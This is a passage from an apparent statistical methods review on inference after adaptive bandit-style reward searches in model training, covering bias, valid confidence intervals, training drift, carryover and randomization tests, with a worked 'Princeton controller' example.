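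When there is only one search, a researcher can use a round-by-round log to see how the controller reacted to individual results. If it regularly waited much longer to return to a profile after a low measurement than after a high one, the bias may be large. A profile's average is especially suspect if the controller dropped the profile right after its worst result. Under Thompson sampling, another warning sign is that $\sigma$ was set well below the real measurement noise. The researcher can estimate the bias directly by simulating the search with the real noise level.

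A researcher who plans ahead can measure part of the bias during the search. Nie and colleagues describe data splitting, which takes two independent measurements at each pull. The controller receives only one, and the researcher uses the other to estimate the option's value. The held-out measurements don't influence the pull counts, so their average has no sampling bias, and the difference between the two averages estimates the bias in the controller's average. The drawback is that the value estimates are noisier. In their Thompson sampling simulation with five options and 80 pulls, splitting the same total number of measurements raised the mean squared error by 25%.

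In a search over rewards, the researcher could split the held-out problems into two halves and give the controller the score on only one. This removes the bias that comes from which problems happened to be used to test the model. But both halves test the same trained model, so if a training round happened to go badly, both scores would be low and the controller would still respond to that bad luck.

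## Putting valid intervals around the estimates

An estimate needs an interval to show how far off it could be. The usual 95% interval for a profile's value is

$$\hat\mu_a\pm1.96\,\frac{s_a}{\sqrt{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average of the profile's $n_a$ measurements and $s_a$ is their standard deviation. It is valid if the standardized error, $\sqrt{n_a}(\hat\mu_a-\mu_a)/s_a$, follows the standard normal distribution. When the researcher fixes the number of pulls in advance, this is nearly true in large samples. Under an adaptive controller it can be false however long the search runs, even if each profile has a fixed true value and every measurement adds independent noise. Nearly all the known repairs also depend on that fixed true value.

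### Small bias, wrong coverage

Suppose a controller compares a profile with an equally good rival whose value it has measured very precisely. It drops the profile if the profile's average is more than 1.5 standard errors below the rival's. Otherwise it collects so much new data that the early results hardly affect the average.

In 2.5% of searches, the controller drops the profile with an average more than 1.96 standard errors too low, so the 95% interval misses the true value. In 93.3% of searches it keeps the profile, and the interval from the new data misses 5% of the time. The overall miss rate is

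$$0.025+0.933\times0.05=0.072,$$

or 7.2% instead of 5%. A second review of the same kind raises it to 9.2%, and a third to 11.1%.

Bias explains little of the excess miss rate. After one review, the standardized error averages -0.13, and a normal distribution shifted by that amount would give a miss rate of 5.2%, close to the nominal 5%. The rest of the excess comes from the shape of the error distribution, because very low averages stay in the log while new data make very high ones less extreme.

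Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, use a two-stage experiment to show when adaptive allocation keeps the ordinary average from being normally distributed. The experimenter first chooses at random between two equally good options, then gives the leader most of the remaining rounds. If the random stage is a vanishing share of a long experiment, the average still has a normal distribution, because the results that decided the split hardly count in it. If the random stage takes half the rounds, those results affect both the split and the final average, and the distribution isn't normal at any sample size.

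### Stable and unstable controllers

In 1982, Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei gave a condition under which the usual interval works. A controller is stable if each profile's pull count $N_{a,T}$ after $T$ rounds approaches a fixed number $n^*_{a,T}$, in the sense that

$$\frac{N_{a,T}}{n^*_{a,T}}\to1\quad\text{in probability},\qquad n^*_{a,T}\to\infty.$$

Two repeats of a long search would then give a profile almost the same number of pulls, even if its rewards differed by chance. In the limit, the standardized error is normal and the usual interval has the right coverage.

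UCB algorithms, which add a bonus of about $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$ to each option's average, are stable. For noise with standard deviation 1, random fluctuations in an average rarely exceed about $\sqrt{2\ln\ln T/n}$, so the bonus eventually dominates them, though very slowly. Wang and colleagues calculate that if an option's average rises by one standard error, it takes about $2/\sqrt{2\ln T}$ times the option's existing number of pulls to offset the rise. That is 68% more pulls after 80 rounds and 38% more after a million.

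Thompson sampling can be unstable, and Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, show why with two equally good options and noise of 1. Let $W_a$ be the number of standard errors by which option $a$'s average is too high. After $t$ pulls, the chance of pulling option 1 next is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{n_2}{t}}\,W_1-\sqrt{\tfrac{n_1}{t}}\,W_2\right),$$

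where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If both options have had the same number of pulls, and one average is a standard error too high and the other a standard error too low, this chance is 92%. It would be the same after 20 pulls or 20 million, because the standard errors shrink but the $W$'s don't.

*Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) reports a simulation of 10,000 searches, each with 10,000 pulls. When the two options were equally good, the first option's share of the pulls was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a 90/10 split was about as likely as a 50/50 split. When the options differed by one standard deviation of the noise, the pull counts settled near predictable values.

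Epsilon-greedy has a similar problem. It pulls the current leader in most rounds and picks at random in the rest. When two profiles are tied, the final split of pulls depends on which one led and for how long. Guaranteeing each profile a minimum share doesn't prevent this.

If a single profile is best, the problem disappears for Thompson sampling in the long run, but a researcher can't rely on this. How soon the counts settle depends on the unknown gaps between profiles, and over 80 rounds a small gap has much the same effect as a tie.

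### Making Thompson sampling stable

Halder and colleagues restore stability by widening the random scores. Their version multiplies the variance of every score by a factor $\gamma_T$ that grows slowly with the length of the search. The chance of pulling option 1 becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\gamma_T}}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{n_2}{t}}\,W_1-\sqrt{\tfrac{n_1}{t}}\,W_2\Big)\right).$$

With $\gamma_T=4$, the 92% in the earlier example falls to 76%, so luck has less influence on the next choice. Halder and colleagues prove stability when at most two options are tied for best. Yan and Zhong extend the proof to any number of ties and allow the factor to grow as slowly as the researcher likes. They also prove that it works to keep the original variance and instead add a UCB-style bonus to each score.

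In a simulation with four options and 10,000 pulls, Halder and colleagues found that ordinary intervals had close to their intended coverage at every level from 75% to 99%. Yan and Zhong simulated six options, three of them tied for best. Coverage of the ordinary 95% intervals stayed clearly below 95% under plain Thompson sampling but came close to 95% under both modified versions.

This approach pulls inferior options more often, which increases regret. Yan and Zhong's suggested factor, $(1+\ln\ln T)^2$, is about 6 for an 80-round search. With a factor of 6, inferior options in long searches get up to about six times as many pulls as under plain Thompson sampling. The interval doesn't have to be wider, since inferior options end up with more data.

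The Princeton controller probably had this protection by accident. Its eight final estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.0055, which would be very unlikely if single measurements had noise near the controller's $\sigma$ of 0.55. Its scores therefore varied much more than the data required.

### Weighting by selection probability

If a controller isn't stable, a researcher can still look for a valid interval in several ways, and Bibaut and Kallus explain how these are related. Weighting the measurements can restore a normal distribution, but it loses some information. Intervals that hold at every moment of the search don't require a normal distribution, but they tend to be wide. Simulating the search can show the true distribution of the average, whatever its shape, but only if the simulation is realistic.

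Inverse-probability weighting starts from each round's selection probability $e_t(a)$, the chance that the controller would pick profile $a$ given everything seen before round $t$. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu_a^{\text{IPW}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{e_t(a)}\,y_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the measurement and $\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}$ is 1 if the controller picked the profile and 0 if it didn't. Each term has an expected value of $e_t(a)\times\mu_a/e_t(a)=\mu_a$, so the estimate has no bias.

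The augmented version includes a guess $m_t$ of the profile's value and weights only the surprise:

$$\Gamma_t=m_t+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{e_t(a)}\,(y_t-m_t).$$

The guess must come from earlier rounds. It can be wrong without causing bias, but a good guess makes the terms much less variable. The example below starts from a guess of 0.20, then uses the profile's average so far.

| Round | Selection probability | Measurement | Inverse-probability term | Augmented term |
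|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 | 0.20 + 0.10/0.50 = 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | not picked | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 | 0.30 - 0.10/0.25 = -0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | not picked | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.27/0.02 = 13.50 | 0.25 + 0.02/0.02 = 1.25 |
| Average | | 0.257 | 2.98 | 0.42 |

After four rounds the two weighted estimates are 0.35 and 0.21, both plausible. Weighting then multiplies the fifth round's result by 50, which raises the plain weighted estimate to 2.98, nearly ten times the largest measurement. The estimator can still be unbiased, because in 49 searches out of 50 the controller wouldn't pick the profile in that round and the estimate would be a little too low.

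With a perfect guess, the variance of one augmented term is $s^2/e_t(a)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a measurement. The variance is $8s^2$ when the probability is 12.5%, which is an even share among eight profiles, and $50s^2$ when it is 2%. A single round at 2% has a limited effect on the estimate's variance over a whole search. But if a profile's probability is 12.5% for 40 rounds and 2% for the next 40, the estimate's variance is 3.6 times as large as with an even share throughout, and the interval is 1.9 times as wide.

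Weighting also doesn't guarantee that an estimate is normally distributed. In another example from Bibaut and Kallus, a short trial of two equally good options decides which one gets a large share of the later rounds. If the shares are 90% and 10% and the measurements centre on zero, the weighted estimate for one option follows a narrow bell curve in half the searches and one three times as wide in the other half. A 95% interval based on the average variance would miss the true value in almost none of the searches with the narrow curve and about 14% of those with the wide one.

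### Adaptive weights

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, fix this by giving less weight to rounds in which the profile was unlikely to be picked:

$$\hat\mu_a^{h}=\frac{\sum_t h_t\,\Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

A round adds about $h_t^2s^2/e_t(a)$ to the variance of the numerator. If $h_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{e_t(a)}$, every round adds the same amount, whatever the controller does. The total variance is then predictable, which makes the standardized error normal in large samples. The interval is

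$$\hat\mu_a^{h}\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t h_t^2(\Gamma_t-\hat\mu_a^{h})^2}}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

The adaptive weights cause a small bias that disappears as the search gets longer. In the example with 40 rounds at 12.5% and 40 at 2%, the weighted interval is about 9% wider than an ordinary interval based on the expected 5.8 pulls. Without adaptive weights, the augmented estimate gives an interval 45% wider than the ordinary one.

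Hadad and colleagues tested the method on three options, in settings where the gaps between their true values were zero, small or large, with searches of up to 100,000 pulls. When the gaps were small or zero, intervals around the ordinary average contained the true value far less often than the intended 95% of the time. Intervals from adaptive weights had roughly the intended coverage. A second weighting scheme produced narrower intervals than the square-root rule because it gives even less weight to rounds in which the option was unlikely to be chosen.

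The method works only if selection probabilities don't shrink too fast. The theorem allows them to fall as quickly as $Ct^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is below 1, and the simulations used a minimum of $t^{-0.7}/K$ for $K$ options. With eight profiles and 80 rounds, that minimum guarantees each profile an average of only 1.2 pulls, so a short search needs a much higher minimum.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, extend the square-root idea to more complex questions. An M-estimator is any estimate found by maximizing a total score over the data, such as a regression fitted by least squares or maximum likelihood. Their version maximizes

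$$\sum_t\sqrt{\frac{\pi^*(a_t)}{e_t(a_t)}}\;m_\theta(y_t,x_t,a_t),$$

where $m_\theta$ measures how well parameters $\theta$ fit the result, $x_t$ holds other information about the round, and $\pi^*$ is a set of fixed probabilities, usually equal ones. A measurement taken at a probability of 2% gets 2.5 times the weight of one taken at 12.5%, compared with 6.25 times under inverse-probability weighting.

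A researcher could use this method to estimate how the principal's value depends on the profile and the difficulty of the test problems. The regression model has to be correct, and each round has to count as one data point, because all the problems in a round test the same trained models.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the coverage holds uniformly, so one sample size is large enough for every possible set of true values. Without this property, however large the sample, some set of true values would give poor coverage, most likely one where options are nearly tied. With two tied options and 1,000 pulls under Thompson sampling, the weighted estimate's standardized errors were much closer to a bell curve than the unweighted estimate's.

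### Setting and recording the probabilities

Researchers can't add these safeguards after the search. Before it starts, they need to set a minimum selection probability $\delta$ for every profile. If the controller would pick profile $a$ with probability $p_a$, the adjusted probability is

$$e(a)=\delta+(1-K\delta)\,p_a.$$

With eight profiles and $\delta=0.05$, no result ever gets multiplied by more than 20.

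Thompson sampling doesn't compute $p_a$ directly, since it draws one random score per profile and picks the highest. Simulation supplies the missing number in each round:

1. Freeze the controller's current averages and counts.
2. Draw 100,000 complete sets of scores from them.
3. Record the share of sets in which each profile has the highest score.
4. Apply the minimum probability to these shares and save the result.
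5. Pick the next profile at random using the saved probabilities.

With 100,000 draws, the error in a probability of 5% is about 0.07 percentage points. With 1,000 draws, the error in a probability of 2% is about 0.44 points, more than a fifth of the probability itself. Step 5 makes even the larger error harmless, because the controller then uses the saved probabilities.

The same calculation, done by numerical integration on the Princeton controller's printed final state, gives the profile with the medium abstention reward a 17.6% chance of being picked next. The default has a 16.7% chance, and the profile averse to false alarms has the lowest, at 9.1%. Weighting would have been mild if every round looked like this, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't publish the earlier rounds.

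The record for each round should include the selection probability of every profile, the chosen profile, the measurement and the controller's settings. It should also include any manual intervention, because a profile that a researcher picks by hand has no known selection probability.

Weighting doesn't work with deterministic rules such as UCB. Given the past, UCB picks one profile with probability 1 and the others with probability 0, so the formula would leave every measurement unchanged but still divide by all $T$ rounds. A profile with ten measurements averaging 0.25 in an 80-round search would get an estimate of 0.03. Hadad and colleagues mention a workaround that estimates the probabilities from past pull frequencies, but it doesn't guarantee a normal distribution. The reliable solution is to let the controller pick at random in a set share of rounds.

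### Working in batches

The analysis is easier when the controller updates only occasionally. Its probabilities are then fixed within each batch of rounds, so the data from a batch are like those of an ordinary experiment. Bibaut and Kallus describe a test that Kelly Zhang, Lucas Janson and Susan Murphy built on this property in 2020. The test standardizes the difference between two profiles in each batch before combining the batches.

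Let $D_b$ be the difference in batch $b$ and $v_b$ its standard error. If the true difference is the same in all $B$ batches, inverting the test gives the interval

$$\frac{\sum_b D_b/v_b}{\sum_b 1/v_b}\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{\sqrt B}{\sum_b 1/v_b}.$$

If the standard errors in two batches are 0.1 and 0.3, this interval is 12% wider than the one from the best fixed weighting. It is wider because the method keeps chance results in the first batch from determining how much the second batch counts.

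Each batch needs enough pulls of both profiles being compared for its estimate to be roughly normal. An 80-round search over eight profiles might have five batches of 16 rounds, which leaves only two pulls per profile in each batch on average. Two or three larger batches would be safer, but the controller could then adapt only once or twice.

Bibaut and Kallus also report a comparison of tests by Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter for Thompson sampling with two batches. One test used the ordinary difference in averages, with its threshold set by simulation. It had more power than the batch-standardized test against every alternative they tried, and came close to the highest power any test could have.

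### Intervals that hold at any time

Another approach uses only one profile's measurements. In the order they are collected, these are independent draws from the same distribution, and the controller's choices affect only how many there are. An interval that is valid for every number of pulls at once is therefore valid for whatever number the controller chose.

Statisticians call a series of such intervals a confidence sequence. One classic version, which goes back to Herbert Robbins, is

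$$\hat\mu_n\pm s\,\frac{\sqrt{(n+1)\ln\big((n+1)/\alpha^2\big)}}{n}.$$

Here $s$ is a known limit on the noise and $\alpha$ is the chance that the interval ever misses the true value, at any $n$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and ten pulls, the interval extends $0.96s$ on each side. The usual interval extends $0.62s$, so the one that protects against error at every $n$ is about 55% wider. To compare two profiles, a researcher can combine their intervals, but the chance of an error doubles unless each interval uses $\alpha/2$.

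Steven Howard and colleagues developed tighter confidence sequences, which Hadad and colleagues included in their simulations. The sequences had coverage above 95% but were often wide. They work with UCB and don't require selection probabilities, but they require a limit on the noise, such as the range of possible scores. A loose limit makes them even wider.

Ian Waudby-Smith and colleagues developed a large-sample version that estimates the noise from the data instead. It approximates the running total with Brownian motion, a continuous random path for which the exact error rates are known. The approximation needs a reasonable number of measurements before the first interval, so this version is much less appealing for a short search.

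Bibaut and Kallus point out that the extra width is wasted when the stopping time is fixed in advance. If a researcher always planned to stop after 80 rounds, the wider intervals protect against stopping times that could never occur. But the researcher needs that protection if the search stops as soon as a confidence sequence for the difference between two profiles excludes zero.

### Simulating the search

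Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, build intervals by rerunning the controller on simulated data. To test whether a profile's true value could be 0.25, they set it to 0.25 in the simulation and choose values for the other profiles. They run the controller many times and record the profile's average at the end of each run. If the average from the real experiment falls in the most extreme 5% of the simulated averages, they reject 0.25. The 95% interval contains every value they don't reject.

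This needs no selection probabilities, works for UCB and trains no models. It does require the exact controller, including its discounting and tie-breaking.

Choosing values for the other profiles is difficult. Their averages contain errors as large as the differences that steer the controller. In a two-stage search with two options, Cho and colleagues found that using the averages raised the false rejection rate by up to 12 percentage points above its target. Trying every combination of values would be safe but impractical, since 20 candidate values for each of seven other profiles give 1.28 billion combinations.

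Cho and colleagues instead raise the other options' averages slightly, by $\ln\ln N/\sqrt N$ for an option with $N$ pulls. This usually leaves the tested profile with fewer pulls, so its simulated averages vary more and the test rejects less often. With this change, the false rejection rate matched its target. They prove the method works in large samples for the two-stage search, for UCB, and for certain randomized algorithms when one option is clearly best. The proof doesn't cover Thompson sampling with ties.

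In simulations with three options and 200 to 1,600 pulls, their 90% intervals had coverage similar to that of weighting methods and were up to 50% narrower for the worst option. In a reanalysis of a survey experiment with 1,000 responses, their intervals were up to 0.1 narrower than those from the best alternative for poorly performing options and at most 0.059 wider for good ones.

The formula for the raised averages needs adjusting for a reward search. After ten pulls it adds 0.26, about 15 times the range of the final estimates in the Princeton log. After two pulls the addition is negative, which makes the simulation less cautious. The theory rules out only additions that shrink too fast, so a researcher would have to scale the addition to the noise and check the coverage separately.

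### An interval for the controller itself

All these intervals describe profiles, but a researcher might instead want to know how well the controller performs on average. A single search is a poor way to estimate this. Suppose two profiles have values of 0.2 and 0.3, and the controller soon settles on the better one in 80% of searches. Its average result across searches is about 0.28. But a search that settled on the worse profile would produce many measurements near 0.2, and therefore a narrow interval that excludes 0.28.

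Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, propose a method for this called Bandit Simulation for Inference. The target is the expected average over all rounds,

$$\theta_T=\mathbb E\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}y_t\Big],$$

where the expectation covers both the noise and the controller's choices. The method estimates each profile's distribution of results from the log, then runs the controller thousands of times on results drawn from those distributions. The mean of these runs is the estimate $\hat\theta_T$.

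The simulated runs also show how much $\hat\theta_T$ would change if each profile's estimated value were slightly different. If $g$ lists these sensitivities and $V$ describes the uncertainty in the profile estimates, the interval is

$$\hat\theta_T\pm c\,\sqrt{g^\top V g}.$$

$c$ is 1.96 for data collected with fixed probabilities. For adaptively collected data, the method needs weighted estimates like those of Zhang and colleagues and a minimum selection probability, and the theorem requires a larger $c$. With eight unknown profile values and known noise, $c$ is 3.94, which doubles the width. If the eight noise levels are also unknown, $c$ is 5.13.

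Praharaj and colleagues tested 90% intervals on three options, mostly in searches of 500 rounds, with 1,000 repetitions. Their method had reliable coverage even with the smaller $c$, though its intervals were generally wider than those of standard alternatives, whose coverage was often well below 90%. Researchers can also use the same log to get an estimate for a different controller, or for random rotation, as long as a computer can simulate it.

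The simulation assumes that a profile's results have the same distribution in round 5 and round 80. For a model in training, this means that nothing the model learns affects later measurements. The method would therefore estimate the value of a controller choosing among profiles whose result distributions never change.

In such a simulator fitted to the Princeton controller's final estimates, no controller could beat random rotation by more than 0.009, the gap between the highest estimate and the average of all eight. The simulator would omit any benefit from one profile preparing the models for another. The target is also the average over all rounds, but developers usually care about the final model.

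### What ten pulls per profile can support

Almost all the guarantees in this field describe what happens as the number of pulls grows without limit, so they provide little assurance with about ten pulls per profile. Yan and Zhong's theorem, for instance, requires $\gamma_T(\ln T)^2/T$ to approach 0, but with their suggested factor and 80 rounds, that quantity is about 1.5.

The usual 95% interval is too narrow with so few pulls, even without adaptivity. When the noise is normal and the number of pulls is fixed, it covers the true mean only about 92% of the time with ten pulls and 81% with three, because the standard deviation is a rough estimate. Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26 fixes this for ten pulls, but only if the noise is close to normal and the number of pulls doesn't depend on the results.

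Robbins's interval is an exception because it holds at any sample size if the limit on the noise is correct. The evidence for the other intervals comes from simulations of much larger searches. The shortest searches that Cho and colleagues simulated had 200 pulls over three options, an average of about 67 per option.

A researcher who simulates a small search beforehand should therefore test the chosen interval too. If its coverage is below 95% in any scenario, the researcher can increase the 1.96 multiplier until coverage reaches at least 95% in all of them. The intervals may then be too wide to separate the profiles.

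| Question | Method | Required record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is a profile, if the controller is stable? | Ordinary interval | Each profile choice and measurement | Counts may settle far too slowly |
| How good is a profile under a randomized controller? | Augmented estimate with adaptive weights | The above, plus every round's selection probabilities | Low probabilities make the interval wide |
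| How do results depend on the profile and other factors? | Weighted M-estimator | The above, plus the other factors | The regression model has to be correct |
| Which of two profiles is better, if the controller updates rarely? | Batch-wise differences | Measurements by profile and batch | Each batch needs several pulls of both |
| How good is a profile, if the search may stop at any time? | Confidence sequence | The profile's measurements and a limit on the noise | About 55% wider at ten pulls |
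| How good is a profile under a deterministic controller? | Simulation-based interval | All measurements and the exact controller | Depends on the values assumed for other profiles |
| How well does the controller do on average? | Bandit Simulation for Inference | Measurements, selection probabilities and a controller that can run in simulation | Ignores everything the model learns |

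## Separating a profile's effect from training drift and carryover

A profile's value changes during a reward search, although most methods for bandit data assume it is fixed. The models usually improve during the run, a trend called drift, so a profile pulled in round 70 acts on better models than one pulled in round 10. Each measurement also partly reflects the profiles used earlier, which is called carryover.

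A simple way to write the measurement in round $t$ is

$$y_t=v_{a_t}+d_t+c_t+\text{noise},$$

where $v_{a_t}$ is the effect of the current profile, $d_t$ is the improvement that training would have produced by then under any profile, and $c_t$ is the effect of the earlier profiles. Differences between the profiles' averages reflect $v$ alone only if $d_t$ and $c_t$ average out to the same amount for every profile.

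### How drift creates a false gap

Suppose two profiles are equally good and the principal's value rises steadily by 0.3 over 80 rounds. If the controller's pulls of profile A fall in round 30 on average and its pulls of profile B in round 50, B's average will be higher by

$$0.3\times\frac{50-30}{80}=0.075.$$

More measurements with the same timing would narrow the intervals around the wrong estimates without shrinking this gap. A controller that uses plain averages can also widen the gap. The models' latest improvement raises the average of the profile it currently favours, while a neglected profile keeps its old average and looks worse by comparison.

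The Princeton run drifted more than enough for this to matter. In their test of 64 solver-auditor pairings, Agarwal and colleagues also averaged each solver's score over all the auditors. The table shows these averages and the scores of solvers and auditors saved in the same round.

| Round | 0 | 11 | 22 | 33 | 45 | 56 | 67 | 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, averaged over all auditors | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.136 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.197 | 0.234 | 0.242 |
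| Solver with auditor from the same round | -0.053 | 0.047 | 0.202 | 0.239 | 0.240 | 0.227 | 0.268 | 0.213 |

The solver's average rose by 0.193, about eleven times the 0.0174 range of the profile estimates in the controller's log, although the log uses a different evaluator. The auditor contributed less after the early rounds. Its score, averaged over all solvers, rose from 0.043 to 0.197 by round 22 and ended at 0.173. The best pair in the grid was the final solver with the auditor from round 22, which scored 0.286.

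The scores in the bottom row of the table are closest to what the controller would have seen. They rose by 0.29 in the first 33 rounds and then stayed between 0.21 and 0.27. Noise could explain the later changes, since each score is based on only two answers to each of 200 problems. A profile that the controller used mostly in the first 20 rounds would therefore have a much lower plain average than one it used mostly after round 33, even if both were equally good.

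### What discounting fixes, and what it costs

Agarwal and colleagues discount old results because their setup is "path-dependent". But even with discounting, the estimate for a profile that the controller has stopped using stays the same while the models improve.

If the controller rotates through eight profiles in a fixed order with a discount factor of 0.9, the measurements behind a profile's estimate have a discount-weighted average age of about six rounds just after a pull and 13 rounds just before the next. If measurements rise steadily by 0.3 over 80 rounds, this age difference creates a false gap of 0.026 between equally good profiles. A plain average would produce the same gap. Discounting helps when the timing is more uneven, or when the drift slows and the early rounds lose their influence.

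Drift slowed in the Princeton run, and the last 20 rounds carry 88% of the weight in the final estimates. But the solver's average still rose by about 0.002 per round between rounds 56 and 79. At that rate, a nine-round difference in the age of two profiles' data would account for the entire range of the estimates. The lowest-ranked profile has the oldest data, as we would expect from drift, but the top-ranked profile's data are also fairly old, so drift can't explain the whole ranking.

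Discounting also makes the estimates noisier, because the discounted pull counts of all eight profiles add up to only about ten. Under a regular rotation, a profile's discounted estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of 2.5 measurements. A plain average would use all ten of the profile's measurements, so discounting roughly doubles the standard error.

### Bandit models with changing rewards

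Theorists have also studied bandits whose arms change in value. Discounted and sliding-window algorithms are designed for values that shift over time. Sliding-window algorithms use only the most recent results. In rising bandits, which Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues analysed in 2022, arms improve as the algorithm uses them.

The guarantees for these algorithms bound regret. They don't ensure that any arm's estimated value is accurate, and they don't provide confidence intervals. The usual models also allow an arm's value to depend on time or on its own past pulls, but not on pulls of other arms. In a reward search, however, every pull changes the weights that all the profiles share.

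Agarwal and colleagues point out that standard bandit algorithms compete with the best fixed profile in hindsight. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds when the models carry over, because it uses the scores a fixed profile would have had on the models the search produced, not on models trained with that profile from the start.

### Carryover and the length of a round

Measurements contain more carryover when the models adapt more slowly. Suppose each round moves their behaviour halfway towards what the current profile would eventually produce. The measurement then reflects the current profile with a weight of one half, the previous one with a weight of one quarter, and so on. If the profiles are in random order, a true gap of 0.1 between two of them appears as only 0.05.

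Longer rounds reduce this problem but leave fewer measurements. In the same example, doubling the length of a round raises the current profile's weight to 75%, and halving it lowers the weight to 29%. If the total amount of training is fixed and measurements are equally noisy, the signal-to-noise ratio for a given gap is about 6% higher with 40 long rounds than with 80 medium ones, and 17% lower with 160 short ones.

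Agarwal and colleagues' results from testing different schedules are consistent with this. The best schedule had 40 rounds of 150 steps per model, while the 80-round schedule had 75 steps per round and the 160-round schedule had 38. The 40-round schedule's final models produced more correct programs and fewer wrong ones, and the 160-round schedule stayed at a lower value during training.

If slow adaptation explains this, 38 steps are too few, and 75 may be too few as well. But each schedule had a single seed, and the test compared final models, not the accuracy of the profile estimates. Determining how long adaptation takes would require several seeds, with measurements at intervals after each switch.

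Some carryover may never fade. If one profile made the auditor stop writing tests, as happened in the fixed-default run, the controller would record the poor results under whichever profiles came next.

### What trials show about time trends

Outcomes in a clinical trial drift when later patients are healthier or general care improves. If randomization stays equal throughout, the trend affects both treatment groups equally on average. Adaptive allocation can give one treatment more of the later patients, which makes the trend look like a treatment effect.

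*Using randomization tests to preserve type I error* (Simon and Simon, 2011) measured this by simulating trials of 50 patients with two equally good treatments. The first ten patients were randomized equally, and each later patient was more likely to get the treatment that looked better so far. An ordinary one-sided 5% test gave false positives in 4.9% of the trials without a trend and 20.5% of those with one. Under equal randomization with the same trend, the rate was 5.0%.

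Their trend was very strong, with the average outcome rising by ten standard deviations of the noise over the trial. This would be extreme in medicine, but perhaps not in a reward search. If the eight Princeton profiles are about equally good, their close final estimates suggest that the noise in a single measurement is only about 0.01. The rise of 0.29 in the early rounds would then be almost 30 times the noise.

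How much drift inflates the false positive rate depends on the allocation rule. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of 100 patients in which the success rate rose by up to 24 percentage points. The false positive rate rose from 5% to almost 25% under a rule that strongly favours the better-looking treatment, but stayed just above 5% under a design that aims to reduce failures without losing power. Rules that protect the control group's share of patients were also robust, which is another reason to guarantee the default profile a share of the rounds.

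A researcher can also correct for the trend in the analysis, for instance by adding a smooth curve for time to a regression. Robertson and colleagues report that this works if the curve has the right shape, but it can reduce statistical power. In the Princeton run, a straight line would have fit poorly because the value rose quickly and then levelled off.

### Randomization tests

A randomization test needs no assumption about the shape of the drift. Simon and Simon describe a version for adaptive trials, which works as follows in a reward search.

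1. Calculate a measure of how much the profiles differ, such as the gap between the highest and lowest averages.
2. Keep the recorded measurements in their original order.
3. Run the controller again with new random draws. Whichever profile it picks in round $t$, give it the recorded measurement from round $t$.
4. Calculate the same gap from the new sequence of profiles.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the original.

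If 29 of 999 repeats produce a gap at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(29+1)/(999+1)=0.03$. Every repeat contains the same upward trend and the same tendency of the controller to follow it, so neither can make the original result look unusual. In Simon and Simon's simulation with the strong trend, this test had a false positive rate of 5.0%. The test doesn't require training any models, but it does require the exact controller and a round-by-round log.

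The randomization test has less power with adaptive allocation than an equally randomized trial has. Simon and Simon chose treatment effects that equal randomization would detect 90% of the time. With adaptive allocation, power was 76% for 50 patients and 85% for 100. Capping the probability of assigning either treatment at 67% raised the power for 50 patients to 82%.

### What the test assumes about carryover

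The null hypothesis of this test is very strict. Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, state it for a single unit that receives a series of treatments. They developed their methods partly for a hedge fund that randomly assigned its orders to human traders or computer algorithms. Let $Y_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the result that round $t$ would have after a particular sequence of profiles. The null hypothesis is

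$$Y_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)=Y_t(a'_1,\dots,a'_t)$$

for every round and every pair of sequences. With eight profiles and 80 rounds there are about $10^{72}$ possible sequences, and the experiment reveals the results of only one.

Under this hypothesis, the choice of profile never affects any result, immediately or later, so there is no carryover and the test is exact. A small p-value therefore means that the choice of profile affected the results at some point. It doesn't show which profile was better, or whether the effect came in the same round or ten rounds later.

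A researcher may want to test a weaker hypothesis, such as that the current profile has no effect on the current round. This can be true even if earlier profiles affect later rounds. In that case, re-running the controller gives the wrong comparison, because the recorded measurements contain effects of the original sequence of profiles. Simon and Simon's proof excludes this case by assuming that each result is independent of earlier assignments, given the earlier results. When they violated this assumption mildly, the false positive rate rose only to 6.4%. Models that carry their weights forward could violate it much more severely.

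Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, extend these tests to comparisons between particular options. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the default and strict profiles are interchangeable, whatever the other six do. The Princeton controller used these two in 19 rounds, which allows $2^{19}=524{,}288$ ways to reassign the two labels. Each relabelled sequence $b_1,\dots,b_T$ gets a weight proportional to

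$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}e_t(b_t),$$

where $e_t(b_t)$ is the chance that the controller would have picked that profile, given the recorded results and the relabelled choices before it. If the researcher goes through every relabelling, the p-value is the share of the total weight that belongs to sequences with a gap at least as large as the original.

The basic version of this test also assumes that earlier profiles don't affect later results. Nair and Janson show that a version of the test remains exact without this assumption under a stricter null hypothesis, that the two profiles are interchangeable in their effects on the current round and all later rounds. The other six profiles can then have any amount of carryover.

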